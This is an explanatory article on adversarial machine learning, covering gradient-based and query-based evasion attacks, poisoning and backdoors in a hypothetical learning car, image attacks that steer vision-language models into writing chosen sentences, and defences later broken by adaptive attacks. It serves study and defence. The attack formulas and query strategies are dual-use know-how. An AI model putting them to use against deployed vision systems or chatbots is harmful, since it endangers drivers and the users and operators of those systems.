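# Adversarial attacks on neural networks and reinforcement-learning agents in deployed products, and the defences against them

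## Learned components and what an attacker can reach

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how someone can deliberately make a learned system fail, and how its builders can defend against this. A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Examples include modern spam filters and the camera software that recognises stop signs for a car. Such systems make many mistakes on their own, but the field concerns only those that an attacker causes.

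*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the first work on adversarial attacks to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, studied spam filters. These filters give each word a weight and mark an email as spam if the sum of the weights passes a threshold. A spammer can keep the sum below the threshold by misspelling words with high weights or adding words common in honest mail, while leaving the message understandable to a human reader. In 2005 spammers moved their text into attached images, and when filters began reading text in images, spammers covered the images in random noise.

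Many researchers date the field only from December 2013, when *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, reported the same weakness in the best image-recognition networks then available. For every network and picture they tested, they found a change that a person could hardly see but that made the network give the wrong answer. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. On images of handwritten digits, random noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left 51% of the answers correct, while chosen changes about a sixteenth of that size left none correct, so general fragility does not explain the result. Biggio and Roli complain that computer-vision researchers were rediscovering what security researchers had known for years. That seems right as history, but the 2013 result also showed that the weakness found in word-counting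 filters was present in the kind of network that was about to go into cars.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. Higham and Higham (2018), in *Deep Learning*, work through one small enough to write out in full. It takes the two coordinates of a point on a map, and its output should show whether the point belongs to category A or B. The calculation runs in layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and a further number (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed S-shaped curve that squeezes it to between 0 and 1. A layer therefore turns a list of numbers a into σ(Wa + b), where W holds the weights, b holds the biases, and σ is the curve. The network has layers of two, three and finally two output units, with 23 parameters in total, whereas one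 of the networks that Szegedy and colleagues fooled had about a billion.

Training means choosing those numbers. It needs examples with known answers, and a loss, which is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from those answers. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes: for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter goes up. Each step of training moves every parameter a short way downhill:

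p → p − η ∇Loss(p)

Here p is the list of parameters, ∇Loss(p) is the gradient, and η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the step size. If the loss rises by 4 for each unit of some weight, and η is 0.01, the step lowers that weight by 0.04. Computing the gradient over millions of examples would take too long, so practitioners use a small random sample at each step and take many steps. Nobody writes a definition of a stop sign at any point, and the process isn't guaranteed to find the best possible parameters.

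When the loss is low enough on held-out test examples, the developer usually freezes the parameters and deploys the network. Attackers can exploit both training and deployment. Anyone who supplies some of the training examples can influence the parameters. Anyone who has a copy of the trained network can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image instead of the parameters, then alter the image to increase the loss, which is roughly how the 2013 examples were made.

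### A car that learns to steer

A driver-assistance system steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road. One such system, openpilot, is open-source software from comma.ai that runs on many ordinary cars. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes openpilot's driving software as two neural networks. The larger one, trained to predict things such as lane lines, road edges and the car ahead, turns camera images into a compact summary of the scene. The smaller one takes the last two seconds of these summaries and outputs how sharply to turn and how hard to accelerate next. Some 500 users made about 87,000 trips with two versions of it over roughly two months. On those trips the learned controller only steered, and conventional cruise control with radar handled the speed.

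The openpilot controller learned by imitating human drivers, but research systems have begun to learn by trial and error. *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) converts real driving logs into simulated worlds, trains a "teacher" driving policy in them using rewards, and then trains a camera-only planner to reproduce the teacher's driving.

A hypothetical production car combines the two approaches, with a camera network like openpilot's and a controller that learns from reward. Its maker buys part of the camera network from a supplier, collects logs from customers' cars, and retrains the controller every few months. The score for each drive depends partly on how often the driver had to grab the wheel. This car has all the parts that matter to an attacker.

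### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent (here the controller) acts in an environment (the road and everyone on it). The state is the full condition of that environment, including the ice under the bridge and the cyclist hidden behind the van. The agent gets only an observation, here some camera images. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. After each action it receives a reward, a number that might be slightly positive for smooth progress and hugely negative for a collision. Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that states calling for different actions can produce identical observations. For example, an empty lane looks the same whether or not a cyclist is hidden behind the van.

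The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, and a transition rule P, which gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and earlier history adds nothing. Training looks for the policy π with the highest value, the total reward that an agent following π can expect from a starting state s:

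V(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s, aₜ ∼ π(sₜ), sₜ₊₁ ∼ P(sₜ, aₜ)

E stands for the average over chance, and ∼ means "drawn at random according to". The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In Murphy's example, a controller that acts every tenth of a second with γ = 0.95 in effect looks about two seconds ahead. At that setting, a collision ten seconds away has about 0.6% of its full weight in the sum. An agent that has only observations to go on, as a car does, faces a partially observable Markov decision process, and its policy has to work from the history of observations.

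Unlike an image classifier, such an agent takes actions that change what it observes next. Goff and colleagues found that a controller trained only on recordings of human drivers passed just 5 of 24 simulated tests of settling into a lane, even though it predicted human trajectories slightly better than the other controllers tested. Small errors carried the car into positions that the recordings did not contain, where the controller made larger errors. Two controllers that had practised in a simulator, and so had learned to recover from their own mistakes, passed all 24 tests. This implies that an attacker may succeed with a series of slight nudges, without making any single output badly wrong.

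### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

Calling a system "secure" means little without a threat model, which specifies the attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, provides the most widely usable scheme, a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in March 2025. It treats generative systems, such as chatbots, separately from predictive ones, which classify or forecast, and the car belongs to the second group.

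The taxonomy lists three attacker goals for predictive systems. An integrity violation produces wrong outputs, such as when the car reads a 30 sign as 60. An availability breakdown denies people the service, for instance by making the camera network so slow or erratic that drivers switch it off. A privacy compromise extracts information about the training data, such as whose trips are in the logs, or about the model, which a competitor might want to copy. Security engineers normally call this a breach of confidentiality, and Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that their field uses "privacy" more loosely.

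Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything, including the training data and the network's design. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs, and grey-box attacks lie in between. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, and regard white-box attacks mainly as a test against the worst case. But Biggio and Roli observe that even a "zero-knowledge" attacker knows what task the system performs, and therefore roughly what data it learned from. Anyone attacking the car knows that its inputs are pixels and that its training pictures show roads. Such an attacker can train a stand-in network on similar pictures, attack that, and try the result on the car. This often works because adversarial examples transfer between networks. Szegedy and colleagues found that many examples built on one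 network also fooled another, even one trained on different data. If the software is open-source, as openpilot is, an attacker can also read the code.

The taxonomy lists six capabilities: control of training data, of the model, of the inputs in use ("testing data"), and of source code, then access to queries, and finally something it calls "label limit". That last item is really a restriction. It covers attackers who can slip examples into the training set but cannot choose the labels on them. Applied to the imaginary car, the list looks like this:

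| Point of attack | What an attacker could do there | NIST capability |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Upload doctored drives, or attach false labels to road signs | Training data control |
| Supplied model | Plant hidden behaviour in the network or code that the maker buys in | Model control, source code control |
| Camera input | Put a sticker on a sign or paint a pattern on the road | Testing data control |
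| Query interface | Feed pictures to the system and record its answers | Query access |
| Reward signal | Grab the wheel on purpose, so that good driving earns a bad score | None by name; training data control comes nearest |
| Other road users | Drive or walk in a way that provokes a bad action | None by name; testing data control comes nearest |

Some attacks involve more than one row of the table. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the camera's view. To use one, an attacker usually has to corrupt the training data and later place the trigger in view of the car's camera.

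The attack in the training-data row is plausible even if there are only a few bad drives among millions of good ones, because networks learn any regularity that lowers the loss, including ones nobody intended. A poisoner would plant such a regularity deliberately. Goff and colleagues introduced one by accident, in a simulator that made new camera views by warping recorded ones. The warping left visible flaws that depended on how far the simulated car had strayed from the recorded path, and the controller learned to steer by them. The engineers fixed this by adding noise that limited the camera network's output to about 700 bits of information.

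*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2018) describes how a vehicle's camera system processes a traffic sign. The camera produces an image file, software converts the file into an array of numbers between 0 and 1, the network turns the array into a probability for each kind of sign, and further software decides whether to brake. An attacker at the roadside can alter only the sign itself, and the alteration has to survive every later stage. Many laboratory attacks avoid this difficulty by altering the array directly.

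None of the rows involves breaking into the car's computers, though that also happens. Anderson (2020) recounts in *New Directions?*, a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, how Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Jeep through its mobile-phone link in 2015 and drove it off the road, after which Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. A software patch can fix that kind of flaw, but a misread sign is harder to patch because the software is running as its makers built it.

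### The field as it looked in 2020

Ross Anderson, who led security research at Cambridge, counted "at least four types of attack" on machine-learning systems in that chapter. His list gives a good idea of what worried a well-informed security engineer as these systems spread.

Anderson describes four kinds of attack on learned components. The first is poisoning, as when spammers sent junk to webmail accounts they controlled and marked it "not spam" so that the filter would learn from those labels. The second is causing wrong outputs in use, which began with the 2013 discovery of adversarial examples and later included stickers that make a car's vision system misread a speed limit. The third is loss of confidentiality, where an attacker sends a model many inputs and builds a working copy from the answers, or recovers sensitive records that a large network has memorised. The fourth is denial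 of service through inputs chosen to take as long as possible to process. A confusing picture might make an image classifier take 20% longer, while language systems could slow down by a factor of hundreds.

The four types map easily onto the NIST taxonomy published five years later. The first two mostly concern integrity, the third privacy and the fourth availability. Like the taxonomy, the list has no type specific to an agent that acts, collects reward and acts again; every item fits a system that takes an input and returns an answer. This reflects the research of the time, which, as Papernot and colleagues had noted, dealt mainly with systems trained on labelled examples. Earlier in the same chapter, though, Anderson comes close to describing an attack on an agent. If cars slow down automatically for pedestrians, he suggests, some pedestrians will exploit it, much as people in India walk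 into congested traffic and flag the cars to a stop. Those pedestrians would be exploiting the driving policy through their own behaviour, without accessing the car's software or altering its images.

A survey from the same year, *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020), fills part of the gap. It sorts attacks by the part of the learning process they corrupt: the state as the agent perceives it, the action, the reward, or the model. Most of the attacks it found tampered with perceptions, which makes them the most similar to adversarial images, and only a few touched rewards or actions. The survey also points out that defenders can have trouble telling an attack from the policy's ordinary behaviour. Checking a stop sign is enough to show that it was misread, but when a car drifts towards the kerb, its log may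 not show whether an attacker caused it or the policy would have done it anyway.

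## Small input changes that cause wrong outputs

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model without changing the model. Researchers measure the size of the change with a norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single input value, and the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs when each is treated as a list of numbers. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 0.02 lets the attacker change every value by up to about 5 on the 0-to-255 scale used in ordinary image files.

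A classifier far simpler than a neural network shows why such a budget can be enough. Suppose it multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and answers "stop sign" if the total is above zero. An attacker takes an image that scores 0.15, lowers every input with a positive weight by 0.02, and raises every input with a negative weight by 0.02. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0002, but together they lower it by 0.2, to −0.05, which flips the answer. With 10 such inputs, the score would fall by just 0.002. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and across 1,000 inputs they typically move the score by about 0.006.

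Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that changing every input to a linear model by ε, each in the direction that raises the score, moves the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. A neural network has no single list of weights, so for small changes its gradient takes their place.

### Attacks that use the gradient

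The fast gradient sign method, from the same paper, applies the trick above to a network:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and J the loss. The gradient ∇ₓJ holds one slope for each pixel value instead of one for each parameter, and "sign" reduces each slope to +1 or −1. The attacker needs the image, its label, the budget ε and a copy of the network. Computing one gradient is enough to produce an image in which almost every value has moved by exactly ε.

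Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. With ε at 0.25, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. Changing pixels by a quarter of the range from black to white is visible, but people still read the digits easily. Photographs need much smaller changes. With ε at 0.007, GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, changed its answer on one photograph.

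One step assumes that the slopes at the original image still hold at the altered one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops that assumption by taking many short steps and recomputing the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The inputs are the same as before, plus a step size α and a number of steps. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget and, at each step, moves every value by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. After the last step, the method returns the current image. The attacker can repeat the process from other random points and keep the best result. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 and a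 budget of 0.3.

The extra steps matter most against networks that resist attack. The same group attacked a network trained on adversarial examples (adversarial training), using CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. When the attack could change each colour value by at most 8 out of 255, the network correctly classified 56.1% of the test images after one fast-gradient step and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD.

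Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at points that were far apart but had nearly identical losses. They therefore conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that random restarts can't rule out a rare point with a much higher loss.

Both methods fix the size of the change and look for damage. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned this round: they fixed the wrong answer they wanted and looked for the smallest change that produces it. The 2013 attack by Szegedy and colleagues had the same aim, but Carlini and Wagner chose a better quantity to minimise:

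‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

δ is the change to the image, t is the class the attacker wants, and Z(x′)ᵢ is the network's raw score for class i, before it converts scores into probabilities. If "stop" has a raw score of 8 and the wanted class, "yield", has 5, then f is 3, and it falls to 0 when the two draw level. κ sets how far ahead the wanted class must finish; at κ = 0, level is enough. The constant c decides how much success counts against smallness.

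The attacker supplies the image, the target class and the network. To keep each pixel value between 0 and 1, the method writes it as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which cannot leave that range, and adjusts w by gradient descent. It repeats the descent with different values of c to find the smallest one that works, then rounds the resulting pixel values to whole intensity steps and returns the image.

Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f and found up to a threefold difference in the quality of the results. They used raw scores because some versions based on probabilities did badly. In those versions, the slope of f was about a millionth near a clean image but about a half at the nearest adversarial example, so any c large enough to start the search made its later steps too large.

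Carlini and Wagner then attacked Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. When any wrong answer counted as success, their attack and both the one-step and iterated sign-based methods always succeeded, and the largest change to any pixel value averaged about 0.004, or one step in 255. With a randomly chosen target class, the one-step method succeeded on 2% of images, the iterated method on 99% with an average largest change of 0.01, and Carlini and Wagner's on 100% with 0.006. Their attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, but none took more than a few minutes per image.

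### Attacks without a copy of the model

Most attackers cannot compute these gradients because the model runs on someone else's computer, but they can build a substitute. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) started with as few as 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. They used the target model to label the digits and trained a substitute network on those labels. They then changed each image slightly in the direction that most affected the substitute's output, used the target to label the new images, and retrained the substitute. Each round doubled the collection, so six rounds produced 6,400 labelled images. Finally, they ran the fast gradient sign method on the substitute and sent the resulting images to the target.

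The target, a network hosted by the online service MetaMind, misclassified 78.72% of these images. A substitute that started from 150 MNIST digits raised the figure to 84.24%. The two substitutes classified only 67% and 81% of clean images correctly, respectively. An attacker needs a substitute that errs in the same directions as the target, and its overall accuracy matters less. With 800 queries and a simpler substitute, the same approach caused a model hosted by Amazon to misclassify 96.19% of images and one hosted by Google to misclassify 88.94%.

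These figures are less alarming than they sound. Papernot and colleagues had trained the target models themselves by uploading MNIST to each service. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google product was a tool for customers' own data, not Google's ready-made image recogniser. The perturbation budget of 0.3 was generous, and the hosted models already got 5% to 8% of clean digits wrong. At the same nominal budget, a network that the researchers trained on 43 kinds of German traffic sign misclassified a somewhat smaller share of the transferred images, 64% to 69%. According to *ZOO* (2017), which introduced an alternative, the substitute method had worked only on small networks and would scale poorly to ImageNet.

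An attacker can estimate a model's gradient from the scores that many services return along with the label. If a service reports "stop sign, 91%", the attacker can change one pixel value slightly and see whether the score goes up or down, which gives an estimate of one entry of the gradient. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, so measuring each one twice would take about 300,000 queries. Much of the design of ZOO and its successors is aimed at avoiding most of these queries.

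*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search instead of estimating gradients. The attack first covers the image with thin vertical stripes, each colour value shifted up or down by ε. It then picks a square at a random position, sets each colour channel in that square to plus or minus ε from the original, and sends the result to the model. It keeps the square only if the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class shrinks. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. Squares work well against image networks whose first layers slide small filters across the picture, because a solid patch changes a filter's output more than scattered pixels do. Using scattered pixels instead of squares raised the average number of queries from 73 to 339.

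The figure of 73 queries is for ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, at ε = 0.05. Attacks on two other networks needed averages of 197 and 31 queries. On the easiest of the three networks to attack, the median was 1, so the opening stripes alone caused a wrong output for at least half of the images. The closest competing attack needed between 1.8 and 3 times as many queries on average.

Random search also exposed a gap in the PGD conjecture. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked the MNIST network that Mądry's group had trained to resist L-infinity changes. Under that norm, the Square Attack left 88.25% of digits correctly classified, close to the 88.13% left by the best white-box attack. Under an L2 budget of 2.5, PGD with 100 restarts left 36.0% correctly classified, while the Square Attack left 2.4%. The network had many adversarial examples that its gradients did not lead to, a condition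 called gradient masking.

Some services return only the label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, showed how much an attacker can extract even from that. The attack begins with an image that the model already gets wrong, for example the original buried in noise, and then repeats three steps:

1. Move towards the original by repeated halving until the image sits just on the wrong side of the boundary between the right answer and a wrong one.
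2. Send the model many copies of this image, each with a small random change u, and record φ = +1 if the answer is still wrong and −1 if it is right. The average of φ · u points roughly along the gradient, away from the correct answer.
3. Step in that direction, halving the step if necessary so that the answer stays wrong.

Each pass brings the image closer to the original. Step 2 takes most of the queries, with 100 in the first pass and more in later ones. An earlier label-only method, the Boundary Attack, also tried random moves but discarded any that no longer produced the wrong answer. HopSkipJump uses those failed moves to estimate where the boundary lies.

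| Attack | What the attacker sees | Target | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute model | Label | Digit classifier hosted by Google | 800 in total | 88.94% of 10,000 images misclassified at ε = 0.3 |
| Square Attack | Scores | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Median 11 per image | No failures at ε = 0.05 |
| HopSkipJump | Label | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1,000 per image | Median largest change 0.057 |
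| HopSkipJump | Label | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20,000 per image | Median largest change 0.007 |
| Boundary Attack | Label | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20,000 per image | Median largest change 0.030 |

The comparison is rough because the ResNet-50 tests used different images, but hiding the scores seems to increase the number of queries an attacker needs about a hundredfold. The attack can still be quick. Chen and colleagues noted that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time, so 20,000 queries would take about 11 minutes. They added that a provider could treat a burst of near-identical images as a sign of fraud. A substitute model has an advantage here because, once the attacker has built it, each new adversarial example needs no further queries until the attacker uses it.

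### Why small changes work

Researchers first attributed adversarial examples to overfitting and the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues objected that overfitted networks should each make different mistakes, but different networks often give the same wrong answer to the same adversarial example. They proposed instead that networks behave almost linearly around each image, so many tiny changes add up as they do in the 1,000-input example. They attributed this near-linearity to designers choosing components that make training easy.

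They tested this by making adversarial examples on a deep network and running them through a purely linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. A strongly nonlinear model, which responds only near patterns it has stored, agreed with the deep network in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong. Its average confidence in its mistakes was 1.2%.

Later measurements fit the linear account less well. Many networks compute a function made of exactly linear pieces joined at creases. If the account were strictly true, the path from a clean image to its fast-gradient version would stay within one piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that these paths crossed many pieces, more than paths in random directions. Mądry and colleagues also found successful changes that pointed partly against the gradient. But a network's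 output can still change almost linearly along a path that crosses many creases, if the slopes on either side of each crease are similar. Carlini and Wagner found that the raw score of the target class rose almost linearly between the clean and the adversarial image, with a correlation above 0.9. So although the linear account is not strictly true, networks being roughly linear over short distances is still a good explanation for why one gradient step so often works.

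It explains less well why the danger should grow with the number of inputs. The worked example kept the score at 0.15 whether there were 10 inputs or 1,000. But if every pixel carries some evidence, the ordinary score can grow with the number of pixels as fast as the attacker's shift does, so extra pixels give the attacker no relative advantage.

A second family of theories attributes adversarial examples to the geometry of high-dimensional space. On a globe, a polar cap covering 1% of the surface starts 0.98 of the way up from the equatorial plane to the pole. On a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, a cap covering the same share starts only about 0.07 of the way up, because nearly all the surface lies close to the equator. If a classifier errs only inside the cap, a typical point on the globe is far from any error, but a typical point on the high-dimensional sphere is close to one. A classifier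 could therefore be 99% accurate and still have an adversarial example near almost every input.

Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, so this argument shows what could happen, not whether it does. The best evidence against it as a full explanation comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019). They rebuilt a set of training images to keep mainly the patterns used by an adversarially trained network. A network trained in the ordinary way on these images was considerably harder to fool than one trained on the originals, even though the images had the same number of dimensions and only the patterns available to learn from had changed.

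Their own theory is that adversarial changes manipulate real evidence that people do not use. They define a feature as a function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if it still agrees on average after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each image. Ears and tails would presumably be robust features of a cat. A faint texture common in cat photographs could be useful without being robust, and ordinary training does not favour the ears over the texture because it rewards only accuracy.

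In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 picture, say of a dog, and chose another class, say cat. They changed the picture slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this for the whole training set, so nearly every label looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new network from scratch on only these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs.

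A new network trained on slightly altered images with false labels classified 63.3% of real photographs correctly when the researchers had chosen the false classes at random, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, the researchers labelled every dog as a cat, every cat as some other fixed class, and so on. A network that relied on visible content would learn that dogs are cats and get almost everything wrong, but the new network scored 43.7%. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that help to classify real photographs.

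This also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks that learn from similar data will pick up similar fragile patterns, and a change that exploits those patterns fools both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures. The designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original network.

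Gabriel Goh objected that traces of ordinary, robust features might have leaked into the altered pictures. He found that such leakage could account for a small part of the accuracy in the random version. It cannot easily explain the stricter version, where the visible features point to the wrong class. Goh also showed that the formal definition of a "useful, non-robust" feature is too loose, since it can include a useful robust feature combined with a useless fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this flaw, but replied that networks could not have learned to classify real photographs from such combinations.

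Preetum Nakkiran's deeper objection is that some adversarial examples really are bugs. He constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks, and found that a network trained on them learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) addresses this gap in the theory by defining "adversarial bugs" as weaknesses of one particular set of weights, separate from any feature of the data. A network can be vulnerable to both kinds of adversarial example. An attacker who relies on a substitute model needs features that both models use, while one with access to the target model itself, or with enough queries to it, can also exploit the bugs specific to that model.

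### Models that look at pictures and answer in words

Vision-language models, such as the chatbots of 2025 and 2026 that accept photographs, take a picture and some text and reply in text. In a common design, one network encodes the picture as lists of numbers, and a language model processes these together with the words. The gradient runs all the way back from the reply to the pixels, so PGD carries over with a different loss. The attacker chooses a sentence, made up of words y₁ to y_K, and lowers

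L(x) = − Σₖ log p(yₖ | x, prompt, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

To make a model write a particular sentence, the attacker uses a loss that is small when the model is likely to write exactly that sentence. The attacker moves each pixel against the gradient to reduce this loss, whereas an attack meant only to make the correct answer less likely moves pixels along the gradient to increase the loss. Text is harder to attack this way because an attacker can make a pixel 2% brighter but can't move a word 2% of the way from "stop" to "go". A language model that accepts images therefore gives attackers an input they can adjust much more finely than text.

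Anyone can run this attack on a model whose developer publishes the parameters. For a closed model, the attacker can use a public image encoder as a substitute. The attacker changes a picture of a stop sign until its encoding resembles that of a speed-limit sign, hoping that the closed model's encoder has learned similar features. If Ilyas and colleagues are right about transfer, the attack should work best when the two encoders were trained on similar pictures.

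Query attacks need more adaptation. The Square Attack requires a score for the correct answer, and an interface may return only text. HopSkipJump needs only a yes-or-no test, such as whether the reply mentions a stop sign. But chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same picture can pass the test once and fail it the next time. This is most likely near the boundary between passing and failing, where HopSkipJump takes its measurements, and repeating each query to average out the noise multiplies the number of queries. Forcing a particular sentence should be harder still. After 20,000 queries on ImageNet, Chen and colleagues' images were 13 times further from the originals in L2 distance when the attack had to produce one particular wrong class than when any wrong class would do, and a whole sentence is a far narrower target than one class in 1,000.

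## Adversarial training and the defences that failed under testing

Most early defences against evasion attacks made the attacker's search for adversarial examples fail without removing the examples themselves, so a different search could usually find them. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. Apart from defences with a mathematical proof, the main approach that has held up is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. It gives partial protection but has considerable drawbacks.

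### Defences that hid the gradient

Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in 2015. A developer trains one network on ordinary labels, then a second on the probabilities the first outputs. In both rounds, the software divides the raw scores by a constant, such as 100, before converting them to probabilities. It drops the division once training ends. On one digit classifier, the defence reduced the success rate of the attack they tried from about 95% to 0.5%.

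Rounding explains most of that fall. Suppose an ordinary network gives "stop" a raw score of 8 and "yield" a score of 5, which makes "stop" 95% probable. The slope of the loss with respect to the scores is proportional to the remaining 5%. A distilled network learns scores about 100 times larger, to make up for the division. With scores of 800 and 500, the remaining probability is about 10⁻¹³⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero everywhere, and the fast gradient sign method returns the image unchanged. Carlini and Wagner's attack uses raw scores instead of probabilities, so the rounding does not affect it, and it succeeded on distilled networks every time.

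Other defences clean the image before it reaches the network. Guo and colleagues tried five transformations, including JPEG compression, rounding colours to fewer levels, and rebuilding the picture from patches of clean images. With the strongest, the network still classified more than 60% of ImageNet photographs correctly under attack. Rounded values stay constant under most small changes to the input, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere and useless to an attacker. Some of the transformations were also random, and the gradient for one random draw is a poor guide to the gradient for the next.

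Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found a way round both obstacles. Where a step had no usable gradient, they ran the image through the real transformation on the way forward, but computed the gradient as if the transformation had done nothing. This works because a cleaning step has to leave the picture almost unchanged. If g is the cleaning step and f the network, the approximation is

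∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

When a step was random, they averaged the gradient over many draws. Together the two techniques reduced the accuracy of the strongest transformation to 0%, and the network gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer every time. Another defence randomly resized and padded each image, and its inventors had dismissed an attack over all the random choices as "computationally impossible". Averaging over a sample of those choices reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

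Detectors try to reject adversarial examples without changing the classifier. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten of them in 2017. A later detector, by Ma and colleagues, used a statistic computed from the distances between an input and its neighbours. Athalye and colleagues found that it missed adversarial examples that the network misclassified with high confidence, even when the attacker did not know a detector existed.

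An attacker who knows about the detector can target it as well. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that works against many detectors. The attacker picks a real photograph from another class and alters the input image until its values at some inner layer of the network closely match the photograph's. A detector that inspects that layer then has little evidence of an attack, because the values are close to those of an ordinary picture.

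### Tests built for the defence

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box security without a proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The team's new attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly, while staying within the perturbation budget that each defence's inventors had chosen.

| Defence | Dataset | What hid the gradient | Accuracy under the inventors' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
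|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Steps with no slope | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations | ImageNet | Steps with no slope, randomness | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | A long chain of network evaluations | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. PixelDefend uses an image generator to change each picture slightly into a more probable one.

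The inventors of thermometer encoding also combined it with adversarial training, using their own attack for both training and testing, and measured 80% accuracy. Under the stronger attack, accuracy fell to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training reached without the encoding. The network was trained against an attack that rarely found the most damaging images, which made the training less effective and the original accuracy figure too high.

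The same study lists five signs of a hidden gradient:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make attacks more successful.
- Some images survive even an unlimited budget, which would let the attacker replace the whole picture.

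Researchers began to treat the absence of the signs of gradient obfuscation as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warned that the checklist misses some cases, particularly among defences that add random noise to the network.

Tramèr and colleagues report that almost no defence papers in 2017 tested against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that specific defence. A third did in 2018, and nearly all did by early 2020. The group then picked thirteen recent defences that illustrated different ideas, all from three leading conferences, and broke every one.

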